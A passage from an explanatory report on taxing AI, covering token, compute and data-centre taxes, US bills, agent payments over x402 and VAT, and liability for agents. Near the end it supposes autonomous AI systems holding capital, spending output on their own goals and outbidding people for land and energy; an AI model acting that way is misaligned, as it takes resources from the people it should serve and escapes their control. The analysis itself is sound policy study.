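In the first of three stages, the cloud company compares M's reported token count with its own records, without looking inside the model. This is difficult because M can often split the same text into tokens in several valid ways. M can also misstate which model it ran, or leave out the tokens a model produces while reasoning, which outsiders can't see. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to develop watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the output that could identify the model. They also suggest using sealed areas of a chip, which could confirm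 a count without revealing a customer's data.

If the first stage fails, the government charges M a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, with separate figures for each language. Irwin and colleagues borrow this idea from Norway, which taxes oil at official prices. An average may work badly for agents because one request can take a few hundred tokens and another several million. A company whose agents use ten times the average would save money by failing the first stage.

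The last stage lets outside auditors examine how the model generates its output. AI companies would resist this because it could expose trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has solved the first two stages, so a token tax introduced today would need the third. They still rate the token tax as highly auditable in their comparison with other automation taxes, but this applies only to what the tax might become, since the tools it relies on don't exist yet.

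The scheme is weaker when one company owns both the model and the data centre, as Google does. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to the combined company, which would then check its own figures. Country A also has a problem because the records are in C, and A's tax office has no authority over D.

Much of this auditing may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill. M owes 85 on its 850 fee whether it counts a million tokens or ten million, and S has a copy of the bill. The token count matters if the tax is a fixed charge per token, or if there is no reliable bill, as might happen when M gives its service away, sells it to an affiliate, or includes it in the price of other software.

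A fixed charge per token also gives M a reason to redefine the token. If each token held twice as much text, the same bookkeeping would use half as many tokens and incur half the tax. Text in some languages takes more tokens than the same text in English, so their speakers would pay more. Irwin and colleagues aren't worried about companies using fewer tokens, because that would save energy, but they would set different rates to correct for the differences between languages.

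Irwin and colleagues also argue that tokens are a steadier measure of AI's economic value than computing is. If M's engineers halve the calculations needed to produce the same 1,000 tokens, a tax on calculations raises half as much, while the token count stays the same. But this argument works only for a fixed charge per token. Under the percentage tax they propose, revenue would also fall if M passed the saving on to its customers. They accept that computing may be easier to audit and would welcome a combination of the two taxes.

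### What happens when AI gets cheaper

Suppose a million tokens cost 10 and the government adds a fixed charge of 1, which is 10 percent of the price. If the price falls to 1, the charge equals the price, and if the price falls further to 0.1, the charge is ten times the price. A 10 percent tax would stay in proportion to the price, but its revenue per million tokens would fall from 1 to 0.1 when the price fell from 10 to 1.

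Revenue from the percentage tax recovers if people use enough extra tokens. If use rises by η percent for each 1 percent fall in the tax-inclusive price, a tenfold price fall multiplies use by 10^η and revenue by 10^(η−1). Use grows less under the fixed charge because the tax-inclusive price falls only from 11 to 2.

| Response of use to price (η) | Use, percentage tax | Revenue, percentage tax | Use and revenue, fixed charge |
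|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.1 times | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged | 5.5 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 13 times |

The fixed charge raises more money in every row, but when η is above zero it does so by keeping people from using AI that would cost very little to provide. At η = 1, it prevents almost half of the use that the percentage tax would allow. A government could lower the fixed charge every few months as prices fell, but the charge would then work like a percentage tax with a delay.

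Stanford University's AI Index reported that the price of using an AI model with a fixed level of ability fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Total spending on AI still grew, partly because agents use far more tokens than simple chatbots and partly because models could do new things. This growth suggests that demand responds strongly to lower prices, but we can't tell from it how much was due to price and how much to better models.

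Critics of token taxes cite the Jevons paradox as a reason not to tax AI at all. The paradox is named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. They argue that cheaper AI will spread through the economy and benefit everybody unless a tax hinders it. Irwin and colleagues would meet this objection by starting the tax only once AI had transformed growth and a company's profits had passed a threshold. The delay would let AI use grow first, but a country whose AI supplier books its profit elsewhere might wait a long time for the threshold to be reached.

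### Taxing final use or every use

For now, Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only in final use, for the same reason that VAT does not fall on business purchases. They would tax hardware only if AI systems came to absorb much of what the economy produces. While people still do most of the consuming, a tax on hardware would discourage investment. Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final use, so they would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another.

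Exempting business inputs conflicts with the claim that the tax base will grow as agents trade with agents, because nearly all that trade is intermediate use and would be exempt. A government would have to tax business inputs in order to tax the agents' purchases from each other.

A token tax on final use would also add little in a country that has VAT. If the household in A subscribes to a chatbot for 100, it already pays 20 in VAT. A 10 percent token tax would raise the total tax to 30, while bookkeeping that S produced with the same model would still be subject to 20 percent VAT. The household would have a tax reason to buy the finished service instead. In the United States, which has no VAT, a token tax would at least cover subscriptions that many states don't tax now.

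Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect a compute tax to last longer than a token tax. In their model, production needs physical machines and people or AI to direct them. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, companies can copy the software onto any suitable hardware, so software becomes plentiful and hardware limits production. Hardware's share of income then approaches 100 percent and AI software's share approaches zero. The base of a tax on software income therefore shrinks relative to the economy, while a tax on compute and robots keeps its base.

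Growiec and colleagues compare the taxes by their effect on inequality, but the same change in income shares would also affect revenue. A token tax might do better than they suggest, because in practice the price of tokens covers hardware as well as software. In the example, 250 of M's 850 fee pays for computing. If competition eliminated M's profit, the fee would fall to 250 and a 10 percent token tax would raise 25, the same as a compute tax. The token tax could also be charged where the customer is, in which case A would collect the 25 instead of C.

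The case for taxing electricity alone is weaker under the model. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of all income and that this share has been fairly flat. An electricity tax would be easy to collect, but its rate would have to be high to replace much of the revenue from taxes on wages.

Another proposal would cap the number of computers and robots that companies may build and auction permits to build them. Companies would pay before construction, which would make the charge harder to avoid than a tax on later income. The cap would require countries to cooperate, because a company could otherwise build in a country without one.

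### Models on private machines

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that others can download and run the models. If S ran one of these models on its own computers, it would pay no fee to M, and no cloud company would count the tokens. A 10 percent tax on M's fee would then raise nothing, and S would save 85 in tax as well as M's profit margin.

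Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips, along with technical checks that could show what the chips are doing. A register is plausible for the large clusters that run the best models, but it would be intrusive and expensive for ordinary computers, many of which can run smaller models.

A tax on chips would apply when S bought its machines, so nobody would have to monitor their use. If S spent 100 on chips, a 10 percent tax would raise 10, which A would collect if it taxed imported chips. But the tax would also apply to chips used for games or scientific research, and it would raise no more money from S until S replaced its machines.

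### Whether data centres would move

If C taxed D's sales at 10 percent, D would owe 25, the equivalent of a 42 percent rise in its electricity price. M could avoid the tax by sending its requests to a data centre in another country, which would be worthwhile if switching cost less than 25. The work could move almost immediately, even though the building would stay in C.

In 2009, Microsoft moved its new Azure cloud service from Washington State to Texas, telling customers the reason was a change in local tax law. Washington passed a sales tax exemption for data centres the following year.

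Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. Its legislature's audit commission concluded in 2019 that 90 percent of the data centre investment by companies using the state's tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That figure depends on a judgement about what the companies would otherwise have done. It also applies to a choice between American states, many of which offer similar land, power and legal protection, and their own tax exemptions.

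Moving abroad is harder, because a company has to find enough power, obtain advanced chips and satisfy customers who want their data kept at home. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could send computing abroad, but they don't estimate how much would go. Irwin and colleagues cite research in which lower taxes attracted inventors to a country. This is weak evidence about where companies would put their servers, because companies don't choose sites for data centres the way inventors choose where to live.

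The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) argues that a modest American tax wouldn't stop construction. It notes that construction has quadrupled in four years and that the biggest cloud companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026. This shows very strong demand, but companies received generous tax breaks during the boom, so it doesn't show what they would have built without them.

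A shortage of electricity is a better reason to expect data centres to stay. If companies are already queuing for grid connections, a small tax may mostly reduce the price they are willing to pay for land and power. Once the shortage eases, the same tax could affect where they build. A token tax based on the customer's location would avoid this problem, but A would have to make foreign sellers pay it.

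### What existing tax breaks cost

Many governments still use tax breaks to attract data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks subsidies, counted at least ten states in 2025 each losing more than $100 million a year to such breaks.

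The sales tax exemption covers chips and other equipment that data centres replace every few years, so it continues to cost revenue after construction ends. In the example, a 6 percent sales tax on D's chips would raise 6. If C waived that tax to attract D and then charged 10 percent on D's electricity, the electricity tax would only recover the 6 that C had given up. Ending the exemption would be simpler than adding a tax to offset it.

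In 2026, Virginia's state senators wanted to end the exemption, but Governor Abigail Spanberger's office was wary of going back on commitments to companies that had already invested, as PBS's *Virginia has a data center boon* reports. In June, the Senate's finance committee offered to keep the exemption and charge data centres a fee linked to their diesel generators. Faivre and Cen report that lawmakers later approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio and Utah have also moved to limit their incentives or attach conditions to them.

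Federal tax breaks are larger, although they cover more than data centres. Ramzanali cites figures showing that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. One of the most valuable, bonus depreciation, lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. If a company bought $100 of chips and had to spread the deduction evenly over five years instead, it would lose about $2.30, assuming a 25 percent tax rate and 5 percent interest. That is less than a quarter of the $10 it would pay under a 10 percent chip tax.

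### The token tax bill

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 6 August. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on a new agency that creates jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

A company would pay either 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including some dealings with affiliates, whichever is higher. If the tokens behind M's fee were worth 850, the token calculation would give 17 and the revenue calculation 25.5, so M would pay 25.5. The token calculation applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, for example because the company gives them away. It therefore mainly guards against low or missing prices, and the bill works more like a 3 percent revenue tax than its reputation as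 a token tax suggests.

Both rates rise with unemployment. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the starting rates apply while a measure called U-4 is at or below 5 percent. U-4 counts unemployed people and those who have stopped looking because they think no work is available. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that it will raise little money if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. But wage tax revenue could fall without a rise in U-4, because displaced workers might take worse-paid jobs or retire early.

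The rule for open-weight models could cause more disputes. The company that runs the model pays the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A firm that replaced 50 bookkeepers with the model would presumably owe tax, but a new competitor that used the same model and had never employed a bookkeeper could argue that it hadn't reduced its workforce costs.

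The bill also taxes business purchases, contrary to Korinek and Lockwood's advice. This gives it a much larger base than a tax on chatbot subscriptions would have, but companies that buy AI from several suppliers could pay the tax several times through the prices those suppliers charge.

House leaders sent the bill to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, joined as a sponsor on 20 August. PolicyRisk's summary lists no votes on it.

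### The data centre bills

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, has proposed taxing data centre operators' gross receipts. The staff paper describes a "low single-digit rate". At 3 percent, D would owe 7.5 on its sales of 250, or 15 percent of its profit of 50.

Wyden's staff paid close attention to companies that use their own data centres. If M bought D, D would have no receipts from selling computing to M, so the largest companies would pay tax on at least a deemed amount, based on the data centre's costs plus a profit mark-up. With D's costs of 200 and a 25 percent mark-up, the deemed receipts would be 250 and the tax would stay at 7.5. With a 10 percent mark-up, the tax would fall to 6.6. Writing the mark-up into law would avoid having to argue with every company about the right internal price.

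The deemed minimum might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to data centres that do more than half their business with a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centre services. Smaller companies would pay tax on their actual receipts, and small local operators would be exempt unless they sold to one of these large companies.

For all but the largest companies, the tax would also exempt the part of a data centre built before 2024. If a centre had $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20 percent. The exemption would protect people who invested before the boom, but give older data centres an advantage over new ones that may use less power.

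The paper doesn't settle what to do about foreign data centres that serve American customers, but it would impose a withholding tax on American customers' payments to data centres in space if the owners claimed to be outside the United States. Withholding could also work for data centres on the ground. If A required S to withhold tax on the computing behind M's fee, A could collect 25 on D's 250, but M would have to disclose how much computing it had bought.

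Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the draft would impose the new tax and end several tax breaks for data centres, including bonus depreciation and research credits. In its *Response to Senator Wyden’s Data Center Public Investment excise tax proposal* (2026), Public Citizen supports removing tax breaks. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that experts from across the political spectrum have stressed that tax law should treat different investments alike. Removing bonus depreciation only from data centres would treat them differently from factories, which could still claim it.

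Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers have begun choosing taxes before deciding what they are for. Wyden's plan shows why the purpose matters. A tax on data centres is a reasonable way to pay for the strain they put on local power and water supplies, but a much less natural way to replace taxes on wages, because an efficient data centre could displace many workers while earning modest receipts.

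An electricity tax would fit the first purpose more closely. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), a draft from the Office of Rep. Salinas, would tax data centres' electricity use and divide the money among several federal funds. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for an AI tax based partly on energy use.

Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to introduce it again. Tax proposals have one advantage over other kinds of AI regulation because, as Faivre and Cen point out, the Senate can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

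## Making agents' payments visible and someone liable for the tax

VAT is the largest tax that country A still collects when agents do the work, but A gets the 200 only if its tax office can find the sale and make somebody pay. If a fifth of sales to households went undetected, A would lose 40 in VAT for every 1,000 that households spend before tax. If foreign agents made those sales in place of companies like seller S, A would also lose 9.5 in wage and corporate taxes, and its total would fall from 247.5 to 198. Raising the VAT rate would be a poor remedy, because A would need a rate of 25 percent to collect 200 from the 800 of sales it could still detect, and the higher rate would give more sellers a reason to hide their sales.

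### One payment under x402

Card fees make very small purchases uneconomic. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a flat 30-cent fee, which would take nearly all of a 31-cent payment. The x402 protocol avoids card networks by letting software pay for a single web request in stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency. Nearly all the money paid through x402 is in USDC, a stablecoin pegged to the US dollar.

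Suppose S's agent looks up a company in a commercial database that charges one cent per search. The exchange works like the law firm's purchase of a translation, and the *x402 Specification v2* sets out the details. The database first replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", the price, the token it accepts and the wallet address for the money. The agent signs an authorisation that names both wallets, the amount and a short period in which the payment is valid. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and the paying wallet's balance, then posts the transfer to a blockchain.

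Stripe's *UK VAT charges for US customers* explains that to charge the right VAT, a seller needs to know what it is selling and who and where the customer is. The blockchain record contains none of this information.

| Fact | On the public blockchain | In the standard x402 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, time and both wallets | Yes | Yes |
| The product | No | Web address, sometimes a description |
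| Names of buyer and seller | No | No |
| Customer's country | No | No |
| Whether the customer is a business | No | No |
| VAT included in the price | No | No |

A tax office can't be sure that a transfer is an x402 payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that on the blockchain these payments look the same as any other USDC transfer authorised the same way. The data provider Dune nonetheless classifies x402 payments, with high confidence, as commerce between businesses (*Agentic payments*). A tax office shouldn't rely on that label, because a household's agent leaves the same record as a company's agent, and only the company can deduct VAT.

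Some payments never appear individually on the blockchain. Circle, which issues USDC, offers a service that collects signed payments and posts only the net amounts in bulk. A tax office would have to ask Circle for details of the individual payments.

The protocol could carry tax information without a redesign. The specification has optional extension fields, and a buyer's software must send back whatever the seller puts in them. Sellers could use these fields to ask for the customer's country and VAT number. The specification also allows for payments over ordinary bank networks, where the bank has already identified its customer.

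### How much agents pay this way

Several companies have tried to measure agents' payments, with very different results.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, found 198.9 million x402 payments, worth about $52.7 million, on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million of likely commerce. Hodge then used two tests to estimate how much of that came from agents. The looser test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size, and it attributes roughly $1.9 million (7.5 percent) to agents. The stricter test also requires activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. It attributes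 roughly $150,000 (0.6 percent) to agents. Hodge estimates that agents spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion on five blockchains in August 2026. It attributes 71 percent of the payments to agents, but 88 percent of the money went through a single contract that moves USDC from one blockchain to another. Bitquery sorts payments by size and destination, assuming that people move dollars and agents move fractions of a cent, and puts the agents' total at about $57,000 for the month. But elsewhere it gives the same figure for one group of wallets on the Polygon blockchain alone, and the busiest wallet on the Base blockchain would add roughly $55,000 a month at its usual price. The true total may therefore be about twice as high, which is still a tiny share of the $2.59 billion.

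Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that over 87 percent were for less than 10 cents. Chainalysis treats x402's growth as growth in agents' trade. It supports this with its finding that about 90 percent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests that developers use the wallets for continuing work.

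Hodge and Bitquery disagree about agents partly because their tests make opposite mistakes. Hodge's test classifies an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price as a simple script, while Bitquery's classifies any script that makes one-cent payments as an agent. Neither test can detect whether an AI model chose the purchase. Bitquery's 71 percent is also a share of the number of payments, whereas Hodge's percentages are shares of the money paid.

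The totals differ mainly because the companies count different transfers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied several counting rules to the same 280 days on Base.

| Transfers included | Total |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer from wallets that ever relay signed payments | $42.3 billion |
| Every signed payment | $772 million |
| Signed payments that known x402 facilitators relay | $44.1 million |
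| Of those, payments to services in a public catalogue | $13.3 million |
| Of those, payments with no visible link between payer and seller | $188,000 |

Bitquery counts every signed payment, so its total includes the transfers between blockchains. Hodge counts only payments through known facilitators. Visa's research with Artemis puts the total at $15.0 million up to April 2026. This figure is lower partly because it leaves out test payments and wash trading, in which people trade with themselves.

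Wash trading matters because a high payment count costs little to fake. Facilitators usually pay the network fees, and some public rankings reward services for having a high count. Ling and colleagues traced the money entering and leaving each wallet and found that 21 percent of the 136.7 million payments on Base were fictitious and another 64 percent stayed within groups of linked wallets. Genuine independent trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The range is wide because linked wallets may belong to a company that manages money for many real customers.

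Very little tax is at stake so far. If the $1.9 million in Hodge's upper estimate were all untaxed household purchases, VAT at 20 percent would come to about $380,000 worldwide since May 2025. But the trade could grow quickly. Websites that use Cloudflare already send bots more than a billion "Payment Required" replies a day, according to Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. If each reply led to a one-cent payment, the total would be about $3.7 billion a year.

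These counts also leave out the much larger sums that agents spend by card or through monthly accounts, including the 850 that S pays AI company M. For now, governments can gain more by finding the foreign companies that take those payments than by watching blockchains.

### Electronic invoices

Electronic invoicing covers the most trade. Businesses issue each invoice in a format that computers can read, and in many countries the tax office receives a copy or a summary almost immediately, so it can spot a missing trader quickly. Italy has required electronic invoices for most domestic sales since 2019, and Belgium has required them between businesses since January 2026. The EU's ViDA reforms will extend digital reporting to sales between businesses in different member countries from July 2030.

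An invoice doesn't depend on how the customer pays, so a sale paid for in stablecoins should appear on an invoice just as a sale paid for by bank transfer does. Agents could issue an invoice for every one-cent purchase, but a monthly summary would be cheaper and would work just as well for VAT.

Sales to households are harder to track, because a household can't deduct VAT, so it has little reason to want an invoice. Portugal gives people back part of the VAT on some purchases if they ask for an invoice with their tax number on it. Asking is a nuisance when the purchase is small, but an agent could do it every time. This wouldn't help A with a foreign seller that ignores its rules.

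### Reports from crypto companies

The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) requires companies that exchange crypto-assets for customers to identify those customers, find out where they are resident for tax, and report their transactions. When the customer is a company, the exchange must also identify the people who control it. Tax offices then share the reports with each customer's country of tax residence.

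Crypto platforms in the EU and the UK have been recording customers' activity since the start of 2026 for reports due in 2027 (Wright, 2026, *How EU and UK crypto platforms are already building your 2027 tax*). Hong Kong passed its crypto tax reporting law on 4 November 2026. Companies there will start collecting data in January 2027, and the tax office will share it from 2028 (品傳媒, 2026, *香港立法會通過CARF加密資產稅務申報法案*). Switzerland also plans to start sharing data in 2028 and has approved 57 partner countries and territories (Faridi, 2026, *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting*).

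These reports will show A's tax office very little about the household's purchase. Suppose the household buys 1,200 of stablecoins on an exchange, moves them to a wallet it controls itself, and lets its agent pay a foreign bookkeeper. The exchange reports the total sent to private wallets, but it doesn't know what the money was spent on. When the bookkeeper converts its earnings into ordinary money, its exchange reports them to country B, where the bookkeeper is based, not to A, which is owed the VAT. A facilitator that only posts signed payments doesn't exchange anything, so it may not have to report at all.

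The framework also leaves out some regulated stablecoins that work like electronic money. The amended Common Reporting Standard, an older scheme for financial accounts, covers them when an institution holds them for a customer. In Hong Kong, the amendments take effect in 2028, and the first exchange of data follows in 2029.

CARF is therefore more useful for taxing income than for collecting VAT. It could show B that a company with no declared sales is converting large sums every month, but A would benefit only if B passed that information on.

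### Reports and tax from platforms

Since 2023 the EU has required online platforms to report what their sellers earn from goods, rentals and personal services. The rules define a personal service as work that individuals perform, so a platform would report an accountant's earnings from bookkeeping but probably not the earnings of a company whose AI agents do the same job. Governments could fix this by basing the definition on what the customer receives.

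Making the platform pay the tax is more effective than making it report. Briselius thought lawyers could disagree about whether the EU's deemed-supplier rule for goods covers shopping agents. But Aleksandra Bal of the payment company Stripe writes in Bloomberg Government that if an agent's app authorises the payment and places the order itself, EU law will probably treat the app's operator as the seller for the sales the rule covers. If the app only sends the customer to the seller's own website, the seller probably stays responsible.

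American states already make marketplaces collect sales tax, even on sales by domestic companies. An app that presents several sellers' products and handles the money would probably count as a marketplace in many states. A marketplace often has to start collecting once it reaches $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions a year in a state. If agents paid one cent per transaction, it could reach the second threshold with $2 of sales, so states that still use the transaction test may want to drop it for agents.

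Households that run their own agents would remain out of reach.

### Tax collected during payment

A form of split payment can work even if the seller never registers. Argentina and Costa Rica have made card issuers collect VAT when people pay certain foreign digital companies. In country A, the issuer would add 200 to the household's payment of 1,000 and send it to the tax office. But the issuer sees the seller's name and the amount, not the product, so it may collect tax on an exempt product or from a business that should have used the reverse charge. Country A would need a quick way to refund those customers.

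The EU has so far asked payment companies only for information. Since 2024 banks and card companies have had to report any business that receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter. A test based on the number of payments suits agents well because their payments, as Hodge notes, fall below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold.

An x402 facilitator can't deduct VAT from a payment, because the buyer's signature fixes the recipient and the exact amount. The buyer would have to sign a second payment to the tax office, or pay into a contract that divides the money. Bitquery found a contract on Base that already does something similar. In August, one payment processor used it to take a 1 percent fee on $5.3 million of sales for 26 merchants. A similar contract could send the 200 in VAT to the tax office and the other 1,000 to the seller.

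On Base, however, network fees equal about a fifth of a typical payment, so sending VAT of 20 percent in a separate transfer each time would cost about as much as the tax itself. The facilitator would have to add up the tax on many payments and send it in one transfer. Taxing every payment could also reduce the number of payments. When Base's dominant facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, the number of payments had its largest lasting fall, although Ling and colleagues can't separate the effect of the fee from that of several large groups of wallets shutting down at around the same time.

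Twenty wallets relay nine of every ten payments on Base, and all twenty received their funds from the same source, so governments might have few facilitators to deal with. But Bitquery couldn't establish who owns the wallets, and a seller that wanted to avoid withholding could run its own facilitator, which the specification allows.

### Registering agents

Registration could cover payments that no bank, exchange or platform handles. A government would require an agent's owner to link the agent's wallet to a tax number. The seller and the paying agent would ask for each other's tax numbers before each payment.

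This could work without identifying every customer. If a buyer provided no valid business number, the seller would treat it as a household and charge VAT. S would have good reason to identify itself, because it could then deduct the tax. A household could keep its name private as long as the seller knew which country's VAT to charge.

Public registers of agents exist, but Hodge found that nobody verifies their ownership claims and most participants don't use them. No tax authority appears to require agents to register yet. Even a compulsory register would do little to stop a buyer and seller who both wanted to avoid VAT, since they could leave the field blank and pay from one private wallet to another.

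The table compares how much each measure could reveal about three purchases.

| Measure | S buys from a company in A | Household buys abroad by card | Household buys abroad from its own wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic invoices | The whole sale | Nothing, unless the seller complies | Nothing, unless the seller complies |
| Crypto reports | Nothing, if S pays through a bank | Nothing | Money leaving an exchange |
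| Platform reports | Sales on a platform, if the rules cover the service | Same | Same |
| Collection during payment | The payment | The payment | Nothing, unless a facilitator takes part |
| Registered agents | Both parties | Both, if they register | Both, if they register |

All of these measures are less effective against barter. S might give M its client records in return for 100 off the bill, so the payment would be 750 instead of 850. Tax law generally requires both sides of such a deal to be valued, but an auditor has to know the deal took place. Agents inside one company can also swap work with no payment or invoice. A loses no VAT from either practice if S charges the household the full 200, but it may lose corporate tax if the hidden deal moves profit abroad.

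### Who owes the tax

When an agent buys something for a household, EU law treats the purchase as a direct sale from the seller to the household, according to VATupdate's *Agentic commerce and EU VAT compliance when AI buys for you* (2025). The seller owes the VAT and must find out where the household is. VATupdate warns that the location will be harder to check when an agent places the order, and that consumers may use their agents to evade tax. A household could, for example, tell its agent to give a false address in a country with a lower rate. A government could discourage this by making the agent's owner pay the difference in tax plus a penalty.

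When an agent acts for a company, the company owes the same tax as if an employee had made the deal. S can't avoid VAT by showing that nobody at S approved a particular sale. Mistakes are harder to handle. If S's agent orders M's service twice, S has to reverse the second deduction of 170 when it gets its money back. Visa points out that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents, so S may have to correct its VAT return long before it recovers the money.

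Avi-Yonah and colleagues propose a harm-based tax for the countries where AI's users are, with the AI itself as the taxpayer. The tax would apply to autonomous AI, which they define as AI whose actions neither its programmers nor the company that owns it can dictate, replicate or predict. Their definition includes ChatGPT. They compare legal personality for AI with that of companies, which American law treated as persons for owning property and making contracts long before it held them responsible for crimes. An AI could similarly have a duty to pay tax without having all the other rights and duties of a person.

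Under their plan, the owner would be liable for everything the AI did unless the owner put the AI in a separate company with no other assets. In that case, the AI would pay the tax on its own income. The owner would measure the harm the AI did, for instance by how often it invented facts or how much copyrighted work it used, and the tax authority would audit the result. If the rate were 10 percent for a fairly harmless AI and 40 percent for a harmful one, A would collect 60 or 240 on M's profit of 600.

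Avi-Yonah and colleagues prefer this tax to lawsuits, which can take many years and cost more than most victims can afford. But they designed it to change how companies build AI, and they say it would ideally raise no revenue because the harm would disappear. It would therefore be a poor replacement for taxes on wages.

Avi-Yonah and colleagues also discuss two scholars who doubt that AI should be treated as a taxpayer now. Christina Dimitropoulou argues that legal personality for tax purposes alone would create more administrative work than it was worth. She also thinks a fictional taxpayer would run into the same treaty rules that make this income hard to tax today, whereas Avi-Yonah and colleagues expect a new tax to fall outside those rules. Xavier Oberson would wait until AI has an "electronic ability to pay", which he considers a separate question from whether it should be a legal person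 in general.

The separate company also creates practical problems. M's owners could move its profit out through fees to affiliates, so disputes over transfer prices would continue. They could also withdraw the whole profit of 600 before the tax bill arrived, leaving the company nothing to pay with. A could make the parent company guarantee the tax, but it might as well tax the parent directly.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose the simpler principle that people who use AI should be responsible for the harm it causes, much as employers are responsible for harm their employees cause. Avi-Yonah and colleagues object that victims would still have to sue one case at a time. That objection has less force for ordinary taxes, because a tax office can assess a company without suing it first. Making the person or company behind an agent liable is therefore the better rule wherever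 the tax office can identify that person or company.

Sometimes a tax authority can't identify anyone to hold liable for an agent's tax. Suppose an anonymous group sets up an agent that sells translations, keeps the proceeds in its own wallet and pays for its own computing. The authority could tax anyone who can withdraw the money, but it would first have to find them. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't help much, because somebody would still have to file its returns and release the money.

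A would be more likely to succeed with the companies that the agent depends on. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the money in x402 payments moves in USDC. Circle can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, and American regulators can reach Circle. Mondaq's *Activating HTTP 402* describes the GENIUS Act as the first comprehensive federal framework for stablecoins like USDC, but adds that significant legal questions remain about payments that agents start. But A would need help from the United States, and the agent's owners could switch to a token that nobody can freeze. The agent would still need computing, so C could require data centre D to find out who was behind each large account. Without such a rule, D might know only the wallet address of an agent that paid through x402.

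## Taxing AI-held capital when people consume little of the output

Better records of agents' payments protect VAT revenue only if somebody eventually buys something for personal use. Trade between agents before that purchase doesn't reduce the tax, so country A still collects 200 on the household's bookkeeping.

Suppose instead that AI company M spends its profit of 600 on chips and uses them to train a model that designs better chips. M deducts the VAT on the chips, and no household buys a final product. A bakery also deducts the VAT on a new oven, but the government collects tax later, when people buy the bread. A consumption tax fails only if AI systems or their owners keep reinvesting output or use it for their own goals, and no person ever consumes the result.

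If people's purchases fall from 60 to 20 percent of output, revenue from a 20 percent VAT falls from 12 to 4 percent of output. Getting back to 12 percent would take a VAT rate of 60 percent. If output triples in the meantime, the revenue from the 20 percent VAT still buys as much as before. But people who have lost their wages need support. When a household spends a benefit of 1,200 on goods taxed at the 20 percent rate, the government gets 200 back in VAT and has to find the other 1,000 elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also warns that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities less affordable even as total output grows.

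Growiec and colleagues point out that a country's population loses income that goes to an autonomous AI in the same way it loses income that goes to foreign owners. Country A can't spend M's 600 in either case.

### The harvesting model

Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing an economy where AI systems hold capital and people consume little of the output to harvesting a growing tree, because a bigger harvest now leaves a smaller tree for later.

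In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital. The entity could be an autonomous system, or a company whose few owners already consume nearly everything they want. Each year the capital produces output, which here includes whatever capital hasn't worn out. The entity first spends part of this output on its own goals. The government can't tax that spending, and people get no benefit from it. The government then takes a fixed share, τ, of the rest, and people consume it. What remains becomes next year's capital.

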